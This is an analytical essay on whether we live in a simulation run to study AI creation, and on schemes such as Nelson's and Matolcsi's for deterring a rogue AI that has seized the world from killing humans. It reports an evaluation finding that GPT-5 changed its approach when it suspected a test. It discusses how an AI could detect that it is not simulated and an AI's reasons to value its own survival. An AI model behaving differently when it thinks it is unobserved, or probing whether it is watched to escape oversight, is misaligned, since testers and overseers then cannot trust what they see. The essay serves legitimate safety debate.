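The claim that the maximizer would be indifferent is also less certain than the rest of the theory. An AI that shared its makers' values would have the same reason as the maximizer to find out whom it might meet. *Illusory World Skepticism* describes another possible simulator, a deceptive AI that runs a universe-scale simulation.

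Miller and Turchin predict that our simulation will end or reset after humans lose control to a superintelligence or make it impossible to create one. It might also end once we guarantee that we will create only a certain type of superintelligence.

Nobody inside the simulation could confirm this prediction, because nobody would be left after it ended. If a superintelligence took over and the world continued, the prediction would look wrong, but Miller and Turchin do not say how long the simulators might wait before ending the simulation.

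They also predict that the simulation contains glitches, but none that would influence which AI we build. A friend who works at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice one than a friend at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. This would be hard to check. Bostrom points out that we should expect reports of glitches even in base reality, because people hallucinate, misremember and deceive themselves.

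### Is it suspicious to live now?

The most persuasive entry in the table is our position in time. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* turns it into an argument about probabilities. In its thought experiment, you are a soul about to wake up as one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. You then find that you are among the first 1,000 people trying to influence the creation of superintelligence, which will be the most important event in history. In base reality, the chance of this would be one in 100 million.

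The arrival of superintelligent AI would be less surprising in a simulated world than in an unsimulated one. An AI studying how other AIs come about would simulate many slightly different histories. To save computing power, it would more often simulate the people and moments that most affect the outcome.

Suppose you begin with 10% credence that you are simulated, or odds of 1 to 9, and that being involved in AI is 100 times as likely if you are simulated as if you are not. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 100 to 9, or about 92%. If you begin with 1%, you end up at about 50%. A ratio of 100 seems modest if we accept the figure of one in 100 million for people who are not simulated, because only one simulated person in a million would have to be in your position.

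The author admits being confused that everyone's life contains something very improbable. One reader pointed out that a man named Alex should not be surprised by his name, because given that he is Alex, he was certain to have it. People in many movements believe they are shaping the most important event in history, and each could make the same argument. The author replied that a soul looking down on the world beforehand would notice the people who influence its most consequential event, but not a man named Alex. This reply is fair if superintelligence really will be that consequential.

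Carlsmith raises a more serious objection, arguing that being unusual adds almost nothing to a person's credence in being simulated once the simulation argument is stated properly. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines, each of whom has 60% credence that something prevents simulated people like us from becoming the majority. That leaves 40% for worlds full of simulations, and under Carlsmith's constraint both men must give nearly all of it to being simulated. Trump may appear in vastly more simulations than the janitor, but this only reduces his already tiny credence that he is the original Trump in such a world. Even with just ten full simulations of history and a million more containing only Trump, the janitor's credence in being simulated would be about 36% and Trump's about 40%.

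On this view, 10% can become 92% only if being involved in AI is evidence that simulations are common. Suppose you give 90% credence to a world where 100 billion people live and nobody runs simulations, and 10% to a world with the same original history and a million simulations, each containing only the 1,000 people who influence AI. You then learn that you are one of the people who influence AI. Under the self-sampling assumption, how much this raises your credence in the world with simulations, if at all, depends on the group from which you treat yourself as a random draw.

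| Group | Credence in the world with simulations |
|---|---|
| People who influence AI | 10% |
| Everyone at our stage of history, simulated or not | more than 99.99% |
| Everyone, including 10^20 later citizens of the civilization that runs the simulations | about 0.01% |

The argument from living near the creation of AI assumes something like the middle row. Carlsmith warns that anyone who reasons this way must plausibly also accept a version of the doomsday argument. The bottom row shows why: if a world with simulations also contains an enormous advanced civilization, finding yourself in the early twenty-first century is evidence against that world. The self-indication assumption gives the same result as the middle row, because it favors worlds with more people in your position. But Carlsmith notes that it gives the janitor the same boost, provided the simulations include janitors.

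Miller and Turchin might answer that a maximizer that has replaced its makers has no citizens. This would not help under the rule proposed by Pereira (2017), which weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. Without that weighting, Pereira argues, it would be surprising to be a human rather than one of the far more numerous animals. With it, one enormous mind counts as much as a great many people, so Pereira infers from our being human that superintelligent AI is less likely to dominate the future. Someone surprised to be living now can therefore conclude that there will be no age of superintelligence, rather than that they are simulated.

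Bostrom is more sympathetic to exceptional people who find their position too improbable to be a coincidence. The partial simulations he describes could help explain that position, and would give them another reason to think they are simulated, beyond the one everybody has.

Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree less than it seems. Carlsmith's comparison assumes that at least a few simulations include everyone. If every simulation leaves out the janitor, he can be sure he is not simulated, but a leading AI developer cannot. In the example with the million partial simulations, the developer's credence in being simulated is about 10% under the top row of the table, and the janitor's is zero. Being close to the creation of AI can therefore raise your credence that you are simulated up to your credence that such simulations exist. Raising it further requires one of the contested rules.

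Miller and Turchin argue that people such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk should be much less confident than others that a maximizer is studying them, because their lives are exciting enough to suit a simulation made for entertainment.

### Stopping before a superintelligence, or continuing past it

Simulators may have reason to stop a simulation before its inhabitants finish building a superintelligence. Miller and Turchin think simulating one could be dangerous, because it might find a way to harm the simulators' world. Real superintelligences of the same kind might also consider the simulation a hostile act. It would be safer and take fewer resources to simulate the humans who build the AI and infer from them what it would do.

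How much danger a simulated superintelligence would pose to its simulators depends on how powerful they are. A maximizer that controls thousands of galaxies could presumably run the superintelligence slowly, on a tiny share of its computers, and inspect its reasoning at every step. Simulators only slightly more advanced than we are would have much more to fear. Either kind of simulator might also want to save the computing power that a superintelligence would use.

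Simulators might also stop because they have their answer. One reader of *Our Reality* compared them to someone testing a poker program. Playing 100 million hands from the start wastes effort, because many starting hands nearly always end in a fold. A better method is to play 100,000 starting positions 100 times each, then spend most of the remaining effort on the 10,000 whose results varied most. Simulators who worked this way would run many copies of histories whose outcome was still uncertain and few of those whose outcome was already clear.

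A second reader worried that we might be shut down even if we succeeded at alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). Someone who only wanted to be simulated more often would have a reason to keep the outcome in doubt. That would be a terrible way to approach a dangerous technology in base reality.

Simulators could also have reasons to keep the simulation running. If they want to know what rival superintelligences value, they would miss most of it by stopping just before one appears. A critic of the hypothesis compared this to studying human psychology by examining the single-celled organisms from which humans evolved, since a superintelligence would keep changing long after its creation. Another reader proposed that the simulators are trying to solve philosophy and want to see whether all advanced civilizations arrive at the same values. In that case, they would have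 to let each civilization develop well past the arrival of AI.

If superintelligence arrived and our world continued, that would be mixed evidence about whether we are simulated. Suppose you have 20% credence that you are simulated and think nine in ten simulations of our period stop at superintelligence, while base reality would certainly continue. If your world survived, your credence should fall to about 2.4%. But Bostrom points out that if our civilization came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, his first claim would become less likely, and the other two, including the simulation hypothesis, more likely. Survival would favor simulations that continue past superintelligence over those that stop there.

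### The cosmic host

The simulators might also care what kind of superintelligence we build. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers them alongside other powerful beings who may already exist, such as advanced alien civilizations, their AIs, or gods. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways: we might be simulated, the universe might be infinite or so large that advanced civilizations are bound to arise somewhere, or there might be many universes, as some theories in physics imply.

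The host may care about what happens in places it does not control. Simulators could presumably reach any part of our world, but they might have to hold back because interfering would defeat the simulation's purpose. They could still hope we would freely choose to do certain things. Hosts elsewhere might influence us indirectly, by predicting how we will act and letting the prediction affect how they treat things we care about.

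Bostrom suggests that such beings may share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. These norms might arise because advanced civilizations come to want similar things as they develop, because they bargain, or because each chooses its conduct by modeling the others. We would have practical reasons to respect these norms, since the host could affect our interests, and perhaps moral reasons too. Similarly, if everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.

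He concludes from this that we should try to build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, meaning one that is modest and cooperative and respects the host's norms. Futurism quotes him saying that it should get along with "these other super beings." He thinks it would be unwise to insist that human values must prevail at all costs, or to care only about the welfare of creatures on Earth.

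It would also help if the AI had goals that limited resources could satisfy. Bostrom thinks most human values are like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Giving an AI such goals might be technically easier than fully aligning it with what humans want.

His advice about timing is more contentious. He argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would understand the cosmic norms better than we do and have far more power to act on them. If so, the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build one.

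Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops to check its safety measures, and competition limits the pause because rivals will eventually catch up. In the second, campaigners win a worldwide moratorium shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, and public opposition and the agencies enforcing the ban may both grow stronger during the pause. Bostrom thinks the second pause carries more risk that superintelligence never arrives. If a delay adds little to that risk, he says, the host may prefer us to solve alignment first, provided the resulting AI is also friendly enough to the host.

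This part of the argument is weakest when the host is a simulator. A host that cannot reach our region may want a superintelligence here to act on its behalf, but simulators already have access to our whole world. If they fear a simulated superintelligence or lack the computing power to run one, they may want us not to build it. Bostrom observes that the effect of delay on how much computing they need depends on when they plan to stop. Delay may reduce the amount if the simulation runs until a fixed date, but increase it if the simulation runs until we build superintelligence. Some readers of *Our Reality* liked the idea of pausing AI because the simulators would have to wait.

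*What can we say about the cosmic host* criticizes Bostrom's argument more broadly, for relying on five assumptions that each depend on the ones before. Advanced civilizations have to be rational in some sense we can reason about. Some of them have to coordinate on a large scale and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences have to give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being right, given the earlier ones, there would be about a 17% chance that all five were right.

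Several of the steps could easily fail. Advanced civilizations might ignore everyone else, hide from each other, or shut down most of their activity for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Even those that wanted to cooperate might struggle to negotiate when messages take thousands of years to arrive.

The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A rule is not a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk. The critique does not discuss simulations, but simulators are the clearest case of a party with that kind of power. People inside a simulation might be wise to obey such a rule, but they would have less reason to think it morally binding.

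An even more practical problem is that nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom would reply that a superintelligence could work them out better than we can, and he recommends humility in the meantime. That supports building a cooperative AI, which most people would want for ordinary reasons anyway. It helps much less with decisions such as whether to support a moratorium, where ordinary reasons conflict and the host's wishes would have to decide the matter.

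Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, doubts that any of this should change what we do. He has suggested a hypothesis much like Miller and Turchin's, but he calls it a big pile of speculation and distrusts reasoning from our place in the world. In a reply to *Our Reality*, he adds that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as base reality, so he thinks we should follow roughly the same policy whether we are simulated, unsimulated or both.

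One participant in the discussion objected that if we are simulated, the simulators' conditions for ending the simulation could greatly affect how we should behave. For example, if they plan to end it when superintelligence arrives, each year of delay gives everyone in our world another year of life. But people in base reality who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have the same reason to delay it, so Miles's policy still works in that case.

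Suppose people could build a safe superintelligence, but simulators would end any simulation in which one appeared. The right policy would then depend on whether people live in a simulation or in base reality. Delaying superintelligence would give simulated people more time, but in base reality it would postpone any help a safe superintelligence could give the roughly 60 million people who, by Bostrom's count, die each year.

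## Would a powerful AI spare humans because it might be simulated?

An AI that seized control of the world could not be sure that its world was real, or that nobody was watching how it treated people. Several writers have proposed using this doubt to protect humans. If the AI thought simulators might reward it for leaving humans alive, it might spare us even if it cared nothing about us.

### Nelson's promise

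In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter a rogue AI from destroying humanity on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. He imagined that in 2040 people would build either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal was to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the whole Earth into computers to do this, killing everyone. Nelson suggested making a public promise in advance. If the friendly AI came first, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed and feed the copy everything the original would have seen. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it became friendly and found a harmless way to calculate.

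A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet could not tell whether it was the original or the simulated copy, so it might behave well in either case. Nelson's choice of goal helps the argument, because an AI can complete a calculation even inside a simulation.

In the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and the posts around it, Nelson shows that even a slight doubt about whether it is real could give a rogue AI reason to spare humans. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a rogue by mistake, but nobody knows which, so they toss a coin for the job. The rogue AI values complete control of the world at 1, and control that leaves people reasonably free at 0.999. Alice announces that any friendly AI she builds will simulate the rogue and shut it down unless it settles for 0.999. If the rogue refuses, it gets 1 if it is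 real and 0 if it is simulated. It should therefore settle if its credence in being simulated is above 0.1%.

Nelson thought the plan would need luck, and listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the matter. Its programmers, convinced that their world was real, might have built the same conviction into the AI. It might have the goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He also admitted that no human would accept this reasoning. The philosopher Adam Elga had argued in 2004 that a villain, Dr. Evil, should surrender if he might be a duplicate whom his enemies will torture for refusing. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion, and Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender.

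Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that an AI that has not yet spread beyond its planet would take far less computing power to simulate than a mature one, so advanced civilizations could run many such simulations. An AI at this early stage should therefore take seriously the possibility that it is simulated, and that possibility might restrain it even if no simulators exist.

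### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replaces Nelson's off switch with a reward. Matolcsi assumes that some civilizations like ours keep control of their AI, spread across much of the universe, and use a small share of their resources to simulate societies on the verge of building superintelligence. They watch what happens when an AI takes over. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is barely capable of seizing the world. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, the civilizations could let life evolve on a real planet under a sky of fake stars.

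To earn the reward, the AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. Before it becomes smart enough to work out whether it is simulated, it also has to rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in base reality to use for its own goals, as long as it does not torture anyone. An AI that harms people or starts testing whether its world is real can expect, at most, a server to run on.

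For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in base reality, the choice looks like this.

| | The AI is in base reality | The AI is in one of these simulations |
|---|---|---|
| It spares people | loses 1 planet | gains 10 planets |
| It does not | 0 | 0 |

Let q be its credence that it is simulated. Sparing people gains ten planets with probability q and costs one planet with probability 1 - q, so the AI should spare them if

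10q > 1 - q

which means that q is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI thinks that only half of simulators would pay, the expected reward falls to 5q and the threshold rises to 1/6.

If the AI is in base reality, it can leave the Earth alone and still take the rest of the universe. Sparing humans would therefore mean giving up only one planet, so the prospect of winning a universe is little reason to ignore the simulations. As it expands and no simulators appear, it will become more confident that it is in base reality, but by then it will already have changed its own code.

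The reward could be partial. Matolcsi would reduce it in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some people alive and free. The threshold for two planets is 1/3. He would add ten more planets for improvements to life on Earth that its inhabitants did not object to.

### A trade between strangers

Matolcsi regards the scheme as a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who never meet and cannot affect each other. The parties are people who keep control of their AI and an AI in a world where people lost control. The AI leaves humans a planet because it predicts that people elsewhere will reward AIs that do so. Those people reward the AIs that their simulations show would have spared humanity. Each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do, so neither needs to send a message.

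Humans and the AI can both gain from the trade because they value planets differently. To many people, saving the only inhabited planet in a world lost to AI is worth far more than having ten extra planets in a world that already has billions. The AI's goal is to have more planets, in either world. But someone who thinks value is proportional to resources would lose from the trade, since they would give up several planets to save one.

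How much each successful civilization must give away depends on what share of civilizations succeed. If half of all civilizations like ours keep control of their AI, there is one failure for every success, so each success must give away a little more than one planet in total to make it worthwhile for AIs in the failed worlds to give up one planet each. If only one in a hundred succeeds, there are 99 failures for every success, so each success must give away more than 99 planets.

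For an AI of this kind, the number of simulations doesn't matter. One simulation that offers ten million planets gives it the same incentive as a million simulations that offer ten each. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, therefore thinks that simulations add nothing to the argument and that nobody is tricking anybody. Matolcsi agrees about ideal reasoners, but he still prefers many small rewards because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner. An AI that follows causal decision theory would reject the trade without simulations, since nothing it does in base reality causes anyone elsewhere to reward it. It could still accept the simulated version, because if it is inside one of the simulations, its conduct does cause the simulators to reward it.

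Soares had earlier argued against a weaker plan, in which people persuade the AI to give them half the universe, then use their half to simulate the AI and reward it. If they give back 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi accepts this argument, but in his own scheme the rewards come from people who never lost their universe to an AI.

### Could the AI tell that it was real?

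In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss a proposal they have heard from AI researchers, some of them senior. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until the AI could never be sure it had reached the real world.

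Yudkowsky and Soares think a smart AI could easily tell that the real world is not a simulation. The real world is large enough to contain an explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its physical laws are simple and do not look like a video game with an AI added. The AI could also make a brilliant stock trade and watch the response. If a billion trades followed over the next day, each showing human intelligence, faking them would have required something like a billion human minds.

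These are good reasons to think that today's developers could not fool a superintelligence. They are much weaker for a civilization that controls millions of galaxies, because it could simulate the billion traders or put real ones on a real planet. Matolcsi's AI would also lose its reward if it ran such tests before it changed its code.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a superintelligence might worry a little about more powerful simulators beyond its world. Their main reply is that it would have no particular reason to think those simulators cared what it did to humans.

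### Guessing which AI to simulate

Even generous survivors might not know which AI to reward. Soares points out that the AIs that destroy humanity in other worlds will want many different things. Some may want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and an AI that wants obelisks would have no use for paperclips. The survivors would have a hard time working out exactly what killed everyone elsewhere.

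Matolcsi answers that the survivors can simulate many civilizations like their own and let each build whatever AI it would have built, so nobody has to identify a particular AI. If 1% of real rogue AIs want obelisks, about 1% of the simulated ones will too, and the survivors will reward those with obelisks. An AI that wants obelisks then faces the same odds as any other.

Soares replies with an analogy to gas that was released from the corner of a box long ago and has since filled it. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but almost none of these invented arrangements would trace back to that corner. Likewise, survivors could easily invent plausible worlds with rogue AIs in them, but almost none would match a world that physics really produced. So many worlds could be invented that the chance of anyone simulating a given AI's world is minute. Soares concludes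 that an AI that sees an orderly universe around it should be nearly certain it is in base reality.

Matolcsi objects that the AI cannot check whether physics really produced its world. It may see two-eyed creatures on a planet with a certain gravity, but these details are about as surprising in base reality as in a simulation, so they favor neither. Matolcsi and his opponent could not agree, and each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges.

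This dispute closely resembles the one over Carlsmith's bookshelf. Carlsmith's reasoning implies that Matolcsi is right, provided the AI cannot calculate which worlds physics produces. Someone who thinks simpler explanations deserve more credence can still side with Soares, because a universe with a simulation inside it takes longer to describe than the universe alone.

### Caring only about base reality

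Nelson worried about an AI whose goals refer only to things outside any simulation. The reward he proposed, a calculation finished inside a simulation, would not interest such an AI. Matolcsi's reward avoids this problem because the simulators offer real planets.

Other goals are harder to satisfy. An AI might care only about the world it is in and not value planets elsewhere. It might want to control the people around it, and lose interest when it learns they are actors or programs without experiences. Or it might want something so terrible that no decent simulator would give it ten planets. Matolcsi would then offer it a substitute, such as robot foxes for an AI that loves fox hunting, but he concedes that some AIs might accept no substitute and destroy the Earth.

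An AI might also dismiss simulation arguments altogether and keep the planet for itself. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with so little patience for abstract reasoning could outwit its makers, but he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never act on a simulation argument.

### Refusing to give in to threats

Nelson threatened to pull the plug on an AI that misbehaved. Soares argues that a capable AI would ignore threats as a matter of policy, because agents that give in attract more of them. If people know that the AI won't give in, they have nothing to gain by threatening it. One critic of Nelson's plan added that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand threats before it first looked at the outside world, so anyone who simulated it later would find that threats had no effect.

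Matolcsi agrees that people should not threaten AIs, mainly for moral reasons. He says his scheme only offers rewards, and this seems true for a paperclip maximizer, because if it refuses, it has the same number of planets as it would have had without any simulations.

The case is less clear for an AI that wants only to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI of this kind if it handed the world over to a successor that shared human values. It would have a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. He argues that even an AI that harmed people unnecessarily would be better off than if nobody had created it.

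Whether the AI would agree depends on whether it values the survival of its copies. Suppose there are nine simulated AIs for every real one, and all ten refuse to cooperate. The real one survives, and so do about two of the nine. An AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible to survive has gained from the simulations. An AI that cares only about its own survival, and thinks it could be any of the ten, is worse off, because the creation of the other nine cut its chance of surviving from 100% to about 33%. The offer looks like a threat to that AI, and Soares's argument applies.

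### Simulators who want something else

Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI "for being nice to the monkeys". They might reward it for pursuing its own goals skillfully, or for making corkscrews. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some alien might be upset if the AI spared the humans. They think the AI would have to weigh all such remote possibilities against the resources humans control, which would be very useful to it in the first phase of its expansion.

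Many of these possibilities make no difference to the choice, because a simulator who rewards nothing, or who doesn't care what happens to people, gives the AI no reason either way. The maximizer that Miller and Turchin think is simulating us would be of this kind. Only simulators who reward harming people count against those who reward sparing them. Suppose the AI gives 50% credence to being in base reality, where killing people gains it one planet, 20% to having simulators who give it ten planets for sparing people, and 10% to having simulators who give it ten for killing them. Sparing people then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets, and killing them has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5. The two would be equal if the 10% rose to 15%.

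Matolcsi expects simulations run by friendly simulators to be much more common than others, because the descendants of a civilization like ours have an obvious reason to simulate its most dangerous period. That is plausible, but like Hanson's advice to be entertaining, it relies on a guess about the simulators' motives. An AI does have one piece of evidence that Hanson lacks, because people have written that they would like to reward AIs that spare humans.

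In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq points out that an AI could run rival simulations of young AIs after taking over. If the AI is far more likely to win than humans are, it could run far more simulations than they could, and a young AI would then probably be in a simulation run by an AI.

This would reassure an AI that decides by counting simulations, but it need not affect a paperclip maximizer. In a simulation run by another AI that offers no reward, sparing people would not change how many real planets the maximizer gets. To change its decision, its successors would have to offer more for killing people than humans offer for sparing them. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer more, because some would give several planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would give at most one to keep one. Bushnaq himself doubts that such an arms race would be necessary.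 He expects a well-designed AI to grant humans a share in proportion to their chance of winning, however many simulations anyone runs.

An AI that takes this kind of argument seriously is also open to manipulation by others. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) points out that simulating humanity on Earth takes few resources compared with what a civilization could gain by influencing the small number of decisions that will shape an entire universe. If people can sway a rogue AI by simulating it, a distant civilization might use the same method on a friendly AI.

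### Having nothing to pay with

The scheme also fails if hardly any civilizations like ours keep control of their AI. Soares explains this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which chance quantum events split reality into branches with different outcomes. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success should not infer that we succeed in 20% of the branches that start from today, because the result may already be almost settled and the 20% may only reflect our ignorance of which way. Soares calculates that if success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they had.

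Sparing humans may also mean giving up more than one planet. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI could probably launch its first spacecraft sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach forever, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilizations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million.

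The table shows the resources each successful civilization would have to give up to compensate for one planet, or a year's delay at the higher estimate, in all the failed worlds. It assumes that every winner, human or AI, controls the same amount of resources.

| Share of civilizations that succeed | To cover one planet | To cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 planet | one part in 100 million of its resources |
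| 1 in 100 | 99 planets | about one part in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | ten times everything it has |
| 1 in 2^75 | about 4 × 10^22 planets | trillions of times everything it has |

If the AI gives up only a planet by sparing us, the trade can work even if very few civilizations succeed. If it loses a year, many more must succeed. Matolcsi thinks people could easily agree to devote one part in ten million of their resources to such trades. At the higher estimate of the loss from delay, this would be enough only if more than about one civilization in 11 succeeded. At Ord's figure, one in 500 would be enough. The AI might lose less than a year, since it may need time to think before it sends out spacecraft it cannot recall, and it could build its factories on Mars.

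Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argue that our chances cannot be as bad as one in 2^75. They reason that if Soares's own work makes success more likely by one in ten billion, then the few tiny chance events that determined whether he was born changed the odds by far more than one in 2^75. Soares replies that he meant the figure as the odds at which survivors would no longer have enough resources to trade for a star, not as an estimate of our chances today. He accepts that 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough. But he says survivors whose history split from ours that long ago would have many other lost worlds to help and less reason to care about ours. Matolcsi answers that there would also be many more survivors, and that only the ratio of survivors to lost worlds matters.

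The survivors might also decide not to reward the AI. Soares guesses that people can do more with one large universe than with two small ones, and so would rather keep their planets. Matolcsi worries that his future self, safe and a million years old, might agree, so he wants to commit himself now, while he is still afraid for his friends and their children. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that this is possible, because nothing we do today can bind people in the distant future. He compares it to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep such a vow if it required only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, advises promising only to think carefully about the scheme later, because acausal trade could be dangerous. Turchin points out that the AI would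 not know what the survivors had decided, and might still find a 50% chance of a reward good enough.

### Writing to the AI

Matolcsi says he published mainly to give a future AI evidence that people want to make this bargain. Turchin (2021) addresses the AI directly in *Message to Any Future AI*, which collects around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. He suggests that the AI may be in nested simulations, so even after escaping from one it could not be sure that nobody was testing it. He also argues that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. He estimates that publishing the message raises humanity's chance of survival by roughly one percentage point.

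Miller and three co-authors wrote a similar open letter before the one to the paperclip maximizer. They suggest that people who survive the arrival of superintelligence may play historical games set in our period for countless years, so an AI that seems to be living in our period is probably in one of those games. They promise that if they ever have power over a simulated AI that has treated humanity with respect, they will be kind to it.

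Even if an AI accepted the bargain, a great many people could die. Matolcsi warns that an AI racing to take over before its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, because reaching control first would be worth far more to it than a few planets. Once it was secure, though, it would have no reason to kill people. He thinks his argument is a strong case against being more than 80% confident that a rogue AI would kill literally everyone, but he still wants people to use ordinary means to prevent a takeover. Soares thinks it more likely that aliens would buy stored copies of our minds from the AI, for reasons of their own, and he thinks "the AI kills us all" fairly describes that outcome.

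### Models that think they are in a test

Nobody can test Matolcsi's offer on an AI capable of taking over the world. But developers routinely put AI models in artificial environments, and the models sometimes notice. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly.

A test of this sort is different from a simulation in Bostrom's sense. It consists of software, invented documents and perhaps a few pretend users, and nobody inside it is conscious. The testers live in the same world as the computer that runs the model, and they can retrain or withdraw it. A model that suspects a test is often right, and may find ordinary clues that confirm it. In Bostrom's simulations, the developers, their company and the rest of humanity would be simulated as well, and the model would have no ordinary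 evidence about who was watching.

METR's finding is mildly encouraging for Nelson and Matolcsi, because their schemes work only if an AI's behavior depends on what it believes about its surroundings. But the finding does not show that a model will treat people better if it doubts that its surroundings are real.

Such a model might even take *less* care. Suppose developers tell a model that it is in a simulated exercise when its actions actually affect real people. If the model believes those people do not exist, it has no reason to protect them unless it also believes somebody is judging how it treats them. Nelson's and Matolcsi's schemes depend on that second belief, which an ordinary exercise need not encourage.

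Matolcsi's argument also depends on the AI working out what simulators would reward and acting on the answer. A model might accept his arithmetic in conversation without applying it during a task. Testers could check for this by running the same situation twice, telling the model in one run that the people in it are real and in the other that they are not. If the model behaved the same way in both, either it did not believe the testers or its beliefs about reality did not affect its behavior.

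Good behavior in a test would not prove that an AI would spare humans. A model that holds back because it expects testers to be watching might stop holding back once it is confident that nobody is. Matolcsi responds that a young AI could never be that confident, because simulators far more capable than today's testers might still be watching.
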